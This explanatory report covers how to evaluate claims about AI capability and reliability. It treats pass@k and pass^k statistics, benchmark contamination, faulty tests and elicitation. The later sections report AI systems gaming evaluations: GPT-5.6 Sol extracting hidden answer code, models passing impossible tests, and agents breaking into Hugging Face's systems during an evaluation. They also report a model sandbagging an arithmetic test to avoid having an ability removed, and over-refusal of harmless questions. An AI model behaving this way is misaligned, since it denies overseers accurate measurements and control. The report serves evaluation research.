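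A system is extremely unlikely to produce a long proof by guessing. If a proof has 50 steps, and only one in ten plausible continuations at each step keeps the argument sound, the chance of completing it at random is one in 10⁵⁰. GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about sets of numbers is therefore strong evidence that the model can do mathematics of this kind.

The same success is weak evidence of reliability, since Astra found the disproof only in an extra attempt. Even its six successes in six attempts at another problem don't guarantee a high success rate. A system that succeeds only 61% of the time would succeed in all six attempts about 5% of the time.

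### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers use two measures to separate what a system can do at its best from what it does every time. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

The first is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and the second is the probability that all of them do. With *k* set at 4, they give very different impressions of the same system:

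| Chance of success per run | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.75% | 6.25% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 99% | Over 99.99% | 96.1% |

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) popularized pass@k with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their programming model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but it completed just under 25% of them in all eight of eight attempts.

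That second figure is higher than the formula might lead you to expect. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have got eight out of eight on only 2% of them, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor at others. When success rates vary like this, raising the overall average to the power *k* gives the wrong answer, so an examiner has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results.

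The examiner doesn't know *p*, the chance that a single run succeeds. They have to estimate pass^4, the chance that four runs all succeed, from a limited number of runs. Suppose a system answers a question six times and gets it right five times. Of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers, five contain only correct answers, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Calculating (5/6)⁴ instead gives 48%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

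Which measure to use depends on whether someone can easily recognise a success. A mathematician with a proof-checking program can throw away 99 bad proofs and keep the good one, so pass@100 measures how useful the system is to them. A pharmacist who asks for a dose and gets four different answers can't tell which is right, so they need a system with a high pass^4. For a claim of general intelligence, pass@k helps to show whether the system has an ability at all, provided the answers are hard to guess. Testing a claim that the system can do people's jobs without supervision requires pass^k.

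### How many runs are enough

Demonstrating high reliability takes many runs. A system with a true success rate of 99% would get through *n* runs without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ. The examiner needs at least 299 runs to ensure that a system below 99% would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect record, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

| Success rate to demonstrate, at 95% confidence | Runs needed without a failure |
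|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The example test plan allows twenty runs per task, which would support a claim of only 86% reliability even if every run succeeded. Showing 99% reliability takes 299 runs without a failure. At the plan's limit of $200 per run, that could cost $59,800 per task, so few examiners will check for it on anything but short tasks. If one run fails, the examiner can't ignore it and add a few more, because a plan that allows for one failure needs 473 runs from the start.

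Comparing two systems also takes more runs than people tend to expect. Suppose an old system succeeds in 3 runs out of 10 and a new one in 6 out of 10. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 runs, the split would be at least this uneven about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.37). The new system may well succeed twice as often, but these runs are weak evidence of it. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the examiner would need between 40 and 50 runs of each system to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

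An examiner who tries many probes will see some passes by chance. Suppose a system lacks the ability in question and passes each probe 5% of the time anyway. The probability of at least one pass in twenty independent probes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A developer who ran all twenty probes would probably get at least one pass by luck, and could announce only that one. The examiner could make each probe harder to pass by luck. If the system had only a 0.25% chance of a lucky pass on each probe, the chance of any lucky pass in twenty would fall to about 5%. The examiner could instead keep the original probes and require at least four passes, which would happen by luck only 1.6% of the time. Either rule works only if the developer reports how many probes there were.

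### Changing the wording

Several research teams have tested whether models' success depended on favourable wording by rewriting questions the models already answered well. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned school arithmetic problems into templates so they could change the names and numbers but keep the method the same. They also added irrelevant remarks. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and by about 17.5 points for o1-preview, the strongest model in the study.

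The drop in scores after adding the irrelevant remark is stronger evidence against the models than the drops after changing the numbers. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argue in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* that chance could explain many of the smaller drops, and that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. An examiner who rewrites a question has to check that people find the new version no harder than the old one.

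*MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Huang, Guo and colleagues, took 279 difficult competition problems and made two altered versions of each. The original method still worked on the simple version, but a small edit to the text made it fail on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard versions fell by 16.5 points for OpenAI's o1-mini and by 12.9 points for a reasoning model from Google. Some of this drop is fair, because the new problems need more thought. But the models also applied the original method where it no longer worked, which is the mistake the puzzle about the farmer's bigger boat is designed to catch. Developers have replaced all of these models, so the test designs are now more useful to an examiner than the scores.

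Wording can matter just as much to people. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Only about one person in ten gives the correct answer, E and 7. When Griggs and Cox (1982) asked students to check a logically equivalent rule, that beer drinkers must be over 19, about three-quarters correctly chose to check the person drinking beer and the person who was 16. Burnell and colleagues cite research of this kind to support using varied test formats. A system that solves the beer version but fails the card version has performed as most adults do.

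Rewritten versions tell the examiner how far an ability extends, but they are no more independent than several puzzles of the same type. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of questions:

effective number = total ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of versions in each group, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With 544 questions in groups of four, the effective number of questions is 544 if the versions are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), 218 if *ρ* is 0.5, and 136 if all the versions in each group succeed or fail together (*ρ* = 1). In the last case, three-quarters of the questions do not make the overall score any more precise.

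### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released on 24 November, describes a Google DeepMind test of 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them (the answer is 4).

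A model answers every question six times, without web search or code execution. The main score, family pass^4, is the probability that it gets four attempts right on each of the four questions, or 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 models | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model behind September's AGI claims, solved every family at least once and got 97.8% of its individual answers right. If every answer had the same 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would have gotten 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. Its actual score is much higher than 70%, so its mistakes must have clustered in a few families, whereas random errors would have spread more evenly. Astra therefore seems more likely to have a few specific weaknesses than a general tendency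 to make occasional errors.

Across the exam, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 questions, so mistakes were at least about twice as common on these as on text-only questions. Giving the models more time to reason helped a good deal with text and symbols but far less with pictures.

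For counting questions, solving every family at least once is less impressive than it sounds. A system that can't count the mugs but guesses among five plausible numbers has a 59% chance of being right at least once in four tries. The strict score is therefore better evidence even of basic ability on these questions.

The exam can't be used to estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that had already caused trouble. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures with "shock value", mistakes that would look absurd from such a capable model. The first filter is easy to pass. Over the twenty attempts, a question that every model got right 95% of the time would still have a 64% chance of being kept, by the same calculation as for the twenty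 probes. The exam may therefore include questions that models hardly ever miss. Astra wasn't one of the five models, although OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 was.

The exam's margins of error account for the families. Rojas reports that the researchers measured how much the score varied across 10,000 random samples of whole families, with repeats allowed within each sample. A rough calculation with 136 independent families puts Astra's score between about 88% and 97%. Treating all 544 questions as independent would halve the width of that range and make the result look more precise than it is.

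*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three of four human raters correctly answered each original question in the final set, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average covers only these questions, one of the four raters made a mistake on about 37% of them. Astra scored higher, at 97.8%, but its score also covers the variations.

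Single attempts at the original questions don't give us a human figure to compare with the 92.4%. If people made mistakes at random 9.2% of the time, they would get all 16 answers right in only 21% of families. They would probably do better, since someone who has counted the mugs properly once will usually get the same number again, but boredom could lower their score. Until a group of people has answered whole families under the models' conditions, the exam is only weak evidence that Astra falls short of ordinary adults. It does give us good reason to think Astra's work would need checking in a job that depends on reading pictures.

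### Reliability in longer tasks

Kelly and colleagues limited their exam to questions answered in a single reply, so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools. An agent takes many actions, so it can vary in more ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates three kinds of consistency. Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail. Trajectory consistency compares the actions in each run and their order, and resource consistency compares the cost and time. An agent that reconciles the accounts correctly ten times by ten different routes has perfect outcome consistency. But an auditor may be unable to approve its method, and the next route it takes might be a bad one.

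UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports on ShellBench, a recent test of agents on personal errands. The agents work with emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of them outdated or fraudulent, and attempt each task three times under identical conditions. Outcomes varied a lot, and even GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest score, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

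Some failures happened too often to be bad luck. In one task, the agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school in 79.5% of attempts. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts. Which model did better also depended on the harness. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes. Repeating the runs in only one harness would not have revealed this.

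A headline figure can also depend on how much reliability the examiner asks for. METR's time horizon is the best example. As Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds to many hours. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

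chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the system may finish them in ten minutes.

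METR's estimates from late 2025 show how much the required reliability can matter:

| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks well ahead if a customer can accept failure half the time, but slightly behind if they need success 80% of the time. Extending the Opus curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that estimate is unreliable because it lies far from most of the data, and a few short tasks with faulty marking could change it a lot. METR has since revised its tasks and estimates, and newer systems have much longer horizons.

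The estimates are also uncertain for long horizons, because long tasks are expensive to build and time. When METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 would take a person more than about eight hours. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Once a system solves most of the long tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is longer than nearly all the tasks in the collection, so the estimate depends on a handful of them.

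A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of a given length, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular task will succeed on the next try. The system may solve half of the tasks at that length every time and never solve the others. GPT-4o's results in the simulated shop were closer to this pattern than its average suggests. A customer with one task to delegate would learn more by running it five times than by looking at METR's curve.

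### Do careless mistakes count against intelligence?

People who are clearly intelligent make mistakes on easy questions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, many people say 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Shane Frederick (2005) gave this question and two similar ones to more than 3,400 people, most of them university students. Only 17% got all three right, and even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology only 48% did.

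In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker actually says when tired, distracted or short of memory. For example, someone can lose track of a long sentence and still know the grammar.

Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argues that a machine that fails where people succeed may still have the underlying ability, because something about the test may have kept the machine from using it. The same goes for people who fail where a machine succeeds. He recommends making comparisons fair to both, for instance by giving machines some human limits, giving people some machine limits, or adapting the task to each.

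Changing how a test is given can reverse its result. Earlier experiments had found that language models handled sentences with nested clauses less reliably than people did. Andrew Lampinen noticed in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2022) that the people had received instructions and training, while the models had received neither. When he gave large models a short prompt with some examples, they did better than the people had. OpenAI's change of harness had a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score.

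Firestone's argument could excuse any failure, because a developer can always say that the system had the ability and some unknown obstacle hid it. An examiner should accept this excuse only if the developer names the obstacle and removes it, and the failures then stop. If Astra miscounts mugs because it sees the photograph too coarsely, enlarging the photograph should help. If it still miscounts, coarse vision isn't the explanation. Even a valid excuse may not save the claim that the system is generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues list perception among their ten faculties, so a system that reasons well about pictures it can't read properly still has a weakness by their definition.

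Critics of AI systems make a stronger case by looking at the pattern of embarrassing mistakes than by counting them. People mostly make mistakes on harder problems. Someone who can multiply four-digit numbers will almost never fail at 7 + 5, so an employer who has seen them do the hard work can stop checking the easy work. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that this didn't hold for the models it studied. Newer models improved on hard questions but still made some mistakes on questions that people find easy, so there was no level of difficulty at which users could safely stop checking. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, but the results of Humanity's First Exam suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared.

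Researchers can measure whether two observers fail on the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) did this for image recognition in *Beyond Accuracy*. Suppose people and a system each get 90% of the pictures right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of the pictures and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree in this sense on 82%. The measure is

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

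An observed agreement of 92% gives a *κ* of 0.56, and one of 82% gives a *κ* of 0. In the study, people and the image-recognition programs agreed little more often than chance would predict, although the programs agreed well with one another. People and programs found different pictures hard, which their equal accuracy had hidden.

A mismatch like this weakens any inference from tests designed for people, but it doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, since a general mind could have trouble with things that people find easy. A mistake counts against generality if it recurs across different versions of a task and persists both after a second look and under better conditions. A mistake that appears once in fifty runs, and that the system corrects when the examiner asks it to check both its right and its wrong answers, is about as informative as a student's wrong answer to the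 bat-and-ball problem.

### Repeat, vary, predict and test

An examiner can combine these checks into a procedure that takes a few days per ability. Suppose the system correctly counts the mugs in a photograph.

1. **Repeat.** The examiner asks the same question twenty times in fresh sessions, and the system gets it right 19 times. Guessing can't explain this, and the result supports a success rate of at least 78% for this photograph.
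2. **Vary.** The examiner tries eight new photographs with different objects, numbers and layouts, ten times each. The system is nearly always right on five of them and usually wrong on the other three. In those three, the objects overlap.
3. **Predict.** The examiner suspects that overlapping is the cause. Before running anything else, they collect 60 new photographs, half of them with overlapping objects, and write down that the system will succeed on the 30 without overlap and fail on the 30 with it.
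4. **Test the prediction.** The system gets 28 of the 30 without overlap right and 9 of the 30 with it. The examiner's rule was correct for 49 of the 60 photographs, whereas always predicting success would have been correct for only 37.

The examiner needed new photographs to test the pattern because anyone can find one in eight results after seeing them. If the system had done well on the overlapping objects, the three early failures would have had some other cause, and the examiner would have had to return to varying the pictures. A group of people should also count the objects in the same 60 photographs. If they get most of the overlapping ones wrong too, the system shares an ordinary human weakness. If they get 29 out of 30 right in each half, the examiner has found a gap between the system's ability and theirs.

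The same procedure works on a larger scale. A developer who believes its system is general can predict its success rate on tasks that an outside examiner will choose, each of a different kind. Suppose it predicts 90% and the system succeeds on 31 of 50. A system with a true rate of 90% would do that badly less than one time in a million, so the developer has overrated either the system's abilities or its reliability. Rerunning each of the 19 failed tasks several times would show which.

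## Ruling out leaked answers, cheating, outside help and weak effort

Suppose the system counts the mugs correctly in all 60 photographs every time the examiner runs the test, but the files have names like "4_mugs.jpg". The system may only be reading the file names. Repeating the test can expose a lucky result, because luck changes from run to run, but it can't expose a cause that is present in every run. The examiner has to look for such causes separately.

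### Leaked answers

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in training data, usually happens because developers train on text from the web, where people post test questions and discuss the solutions. Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, adds less obvious causes. Developers may build training sets that imitate a particular benchmark, or mix up training and test data through a programming mistake. They can also learn the answers by taking the same test repeatedly. If a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, a developer can work out every answer from the total scores alone in 101 submissions, by changing one answer at a time.

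An examiner can look for leaks by writing new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for a public set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

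The size of the drop gives a rough idea of how much has leaked. Suppose a system gets 80% on the public questions and 60% on the new ones, and always passes a question it has seen. If *x* is the share of public questions it has seen, then

*x* + 0.6 × (1 − *x*) = 0.8

so *x* is 0.5, or half the questions, provided that people find the new questions no harder.

The best-documented leak is from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. But the original repairs and the release notes describing them are public.

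OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that the software might have gained a setting with that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and it added the setting.

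OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when the prompt identified the task only by its ID. GPT-5 had the correct repairs and might have revealed them, so another model checked the most serious cases for this. This is strong evidence that answers leaked, but it doesn't show how much the leaks raised scores. OpenAI says models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but gives no figure.

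Developers were citing the benchmark as evidence that models could repair software by themselves. A remembered repair is poor evidence of that, even though an experienced programmer might also remember `edit_only` and would not be dishonest to use it.

OpenAI advises benchmark authors to put their files behind a password and to include canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters that let developers find the files and remove them before training. Canary strings only work if developers filter for them, and their filters will miss any copy without the string. Private tests are safer, but the examiner still has to ask who has seen them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI funded the development of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

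The strictest check is to train a model only on material older than the answer. Hassabis's relativity test works this way, and Hawkins suggests doing the same with the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined earlier research and required no experiments. He also suggests removing a subject from the training text in one language, then asking the model to write a textbook on it in that language. Both kinds of test require a specially trained model, so few outside examiners could run them.

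### Faulty tests

Wrong answer keys and badly written tests can make a capable system look weak. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests covered three.

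These faults affected 82 tasks, about 16% of the benchmark. If a system without leaked information couldn't pass any of them, it could score at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so models had little room left to improve without leaked information. We can't apply the 59.4% to the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI had chosen tasks that a strong model often failed.

FrontierMath had similar flaws, although expert mathematicians had written and checked its questions, which typically take a specialist several hours to solve. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released an update on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 of the 350 and removing 12. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of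 50 and removed seven.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the update raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. The old version was therefore still useful for comparing models, but it understated how much mathematics they could do. Judging whether a system has reached a human standard requires knowing its actual level, which a ranking doesn't show.

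An examiner should suspect a faulty question when several strong systems or experts independently give the same "wrong" answer. The best check is to have specialists solve the question without seeing the official answer or the systems' answers. Specialists who see those answers may agree with one too readily, as may have happened with the corrections to Humanity's Last Exam.

### Cheating

A system can also score well without doing the task. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. When METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

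The estimated 50% time horizon depended on what METR did with those runs:

| How cheating counts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, with those runs left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The most generous rule would give it a time horizon of almost seven working weeks.

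The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a system's result. Suppose a system does three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the examiner leaves out the five tasks, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure, the usual rule, may be too harsh, because the system might have been able to do some of the five honestly. Leaving those tasks out can remove the most useful data. When METR left out cheating runs, it had none left for several of its most informative long tasks.

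METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

An advocate could quote 270 hours and a sceptic 11 hours from the same set of runs, so a claim of general intelligence that depends on one such number is weak unless it comes with the rule for handling cheating and the number of runs affected. Ideally, the examiner would close the loopholes and run the tasks again. The instructions should also state clearly what is forbidden, because METR believes the wording can affect how often models cheat.

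Testers can check for cheating by including tasks that nobody can pass honestly. For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model could pass only by ignoring the instructions. GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the tasks in one version of the benchmark.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing the answers. Examiners should isolate test runs from outside systems and check regularly that the isolation works.

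Burnell and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do and what it tends to do. A system that habitually cheats may still have the ability being tested, but letting it work unsupervised is risky, so the cheating counts heavily against a claim that it can replace an employee.

### Help from people

Even if a system does its part honestly, people may have done much of the work. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) said they did so "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

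About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and chose 20 for closer study. An agent noticed a series of short, repeated DNA sequences next to one of these genes. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody knows yet what the new system does.

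Anthropic says its researchers only gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) adds that the researchers gave the agents five example enzymes and haven't described the exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. People with that experience are likely to know which instructions and examples will be productive.

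Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had already been studying the same system for four years. He had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper about the system. In Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he says Claude also had access to parts of the group's Google Drive and Slack messages. The group had analysed data from a 2022 experiment to identify the repeats and had told Claude about it. Anthropic's agents later used the same data to support their finding.

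Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre doesn't claim to have proof that his work reached the model. He told Scripps News he finds it more plausible that the search involved more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Some information could have reached Claude without anyone using private conversations. The Irish Times reports that Mestre is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers the enzymes. Patent applications normally become public after 18 months, so descriptions of the enzymes may have been in Claude's training data, though perhaps without the repeats that Anthropic considers the main finding.

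To describe how much a system did by itself, an examiner can use the three levels of agency that Hawkins proposes:

| Agency | What people specify | Example for the enzyme search |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The problem and what the solution should include | "Look for repeated DNA beside this gene" |
| Medium | The type of problem | "Find interesting new enzymes of this type" |
| High | Only the general field | "Find something worth studying in these viruses" |

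By Anthropic's account, the search was at the medium level. The agents decided which examples were interesting but didn't choose the type of enzyme. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London calls this a real shift from asking an AI to analyse a given dataset. The search still doesn't show that a system can choose and carry out its own research.

Anthropic could test how much the help mattered by repeating the search without the five examples, or with instructions from someone outside the field. If the agents still picked out the same system, that help was unnecessary. Prior knowledge would be harder to rule out this way, because every repeat would use a model with the same training. Anthropic would learn more by having the agents search for a different type of enzyme, then asking specialist laboratories what they already knew. For future claims, the developer should record every prompt, example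 and correction that people supply.

### Weak effort by the examiner

An examiner who guards against inflated scores can still underestimate a system by putting too little effort into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or extra training to bring out its best performance. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues compared the gains from such techniques with the gains from using more computation in the original training. Most of the techniques they studied helped as much as a fivefold increase in training computation, and some as much as a twentyfold one.

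Elicitation still matters for newer systems, since both the harness and reasoning effort affect ARC-AGI-3 scores. According to a page on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results, Epoch significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so a rise in scores at that point might not come from better models.

A limit on the length of an attempt can also lower a score. In FrontierMath, a model must submit its answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and the attempt ends at a million. If many runs reach the limit, the examiner should raise it for a sample of tasks and see whether the score improves. The developer should get a chance to adjust prompts and tools on practice tasks, but not on the real test tasks, because adjusting them there would let the answers leak into the harness. People in the baseline group need similar practice.

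The answer format can cause failures too. FrontierMath requires each answer as a Python function that finishes within 30 seconds and contains no comments. A system might solve a problem and still get no points because its function was too slow. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that superficial changes to a prompt's layout could alter one Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models are probably less sensitive, but an examiner can easily check by reading a sample of rejected answers and asking some questions in a second format.

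Some systems decline tasks they could do. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) asked models harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Llama 2, with its original instructions, refused 38% of the questions outright. The examiner should count refusals separately from wrong answers, then ask the developer for a version with fewer restrictions. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided both the final model and what it called a "railfree" version.

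A refusal still matters if the claim is about the product customers will use. A medical assistant that knows the right dose but won't give it to a nurse can't do the job.

### Systems that recognise a test or hold back

Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score was the probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so random guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. In June 2026, METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, but did not report a rate.

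A system can recognise a test and still give a valid result, as students do in exams. Recognising the test becomes a problem if the system behaves differently because of it. Examiners can check for this by comparing its performance on obvious test questions with its performance on the same problems in realistic work, such as a spreadsheet error it has to notice while preparing a report.

The most troublesome possibility is that a system underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with a document that said a score above 50% would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic ability. It scored 34%, compared with 99% when the document contained no such warning. This artificial setup shows that a model can hold back without being told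 to, but it doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary tests.

A score far below chance is one warning sign of weak effort. On 100 questions with four options each, random guessing gets about 25 right on average, and the chance of getting 10 or fewer is less than 1 in 7,000. A system that scores 10 may therefore know many of the answers and be avoiding them, unless the answer key is wrong or the test includes trick questions.

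Extra training can sometimes reveal a hidden ability. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password. Training these models on a few good examples often restored their full ability without the password. If a small amount of training greatly improves a system's performance, the system probably had most of the ability already. However, these models were made to hide an ability for an experiment, and a model that resisted the extra training might be harder to expose.

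A lack of visible misbehaviour also does not prove that a model behaved well. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

If a developer blames a low score on sandbagging or poor elicitation, the examiner should ask for the same proof as for Firestone's argument about hidden competence.

### Signs and checks

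| Cause | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | The system recalls exact wording, or does worse on new questions | Use private or fresh questions of equal difficulty |
| Faulty test | Strong systems or experts agree on a "wrong" answer | Have specialists solve the question without seeing the official answer |
| Cheating | The system passes a task that can't be done honestly | Read the logs, close the loophole and repeat the run |
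| Outside help | People chose the examples, data or promising leads | Record all help and repeat the task without it |
| Weak elicitation | Runs reach a limit, or a small change in prompts or tools raises the score | Let the developer improve the set-up on practice tasks |
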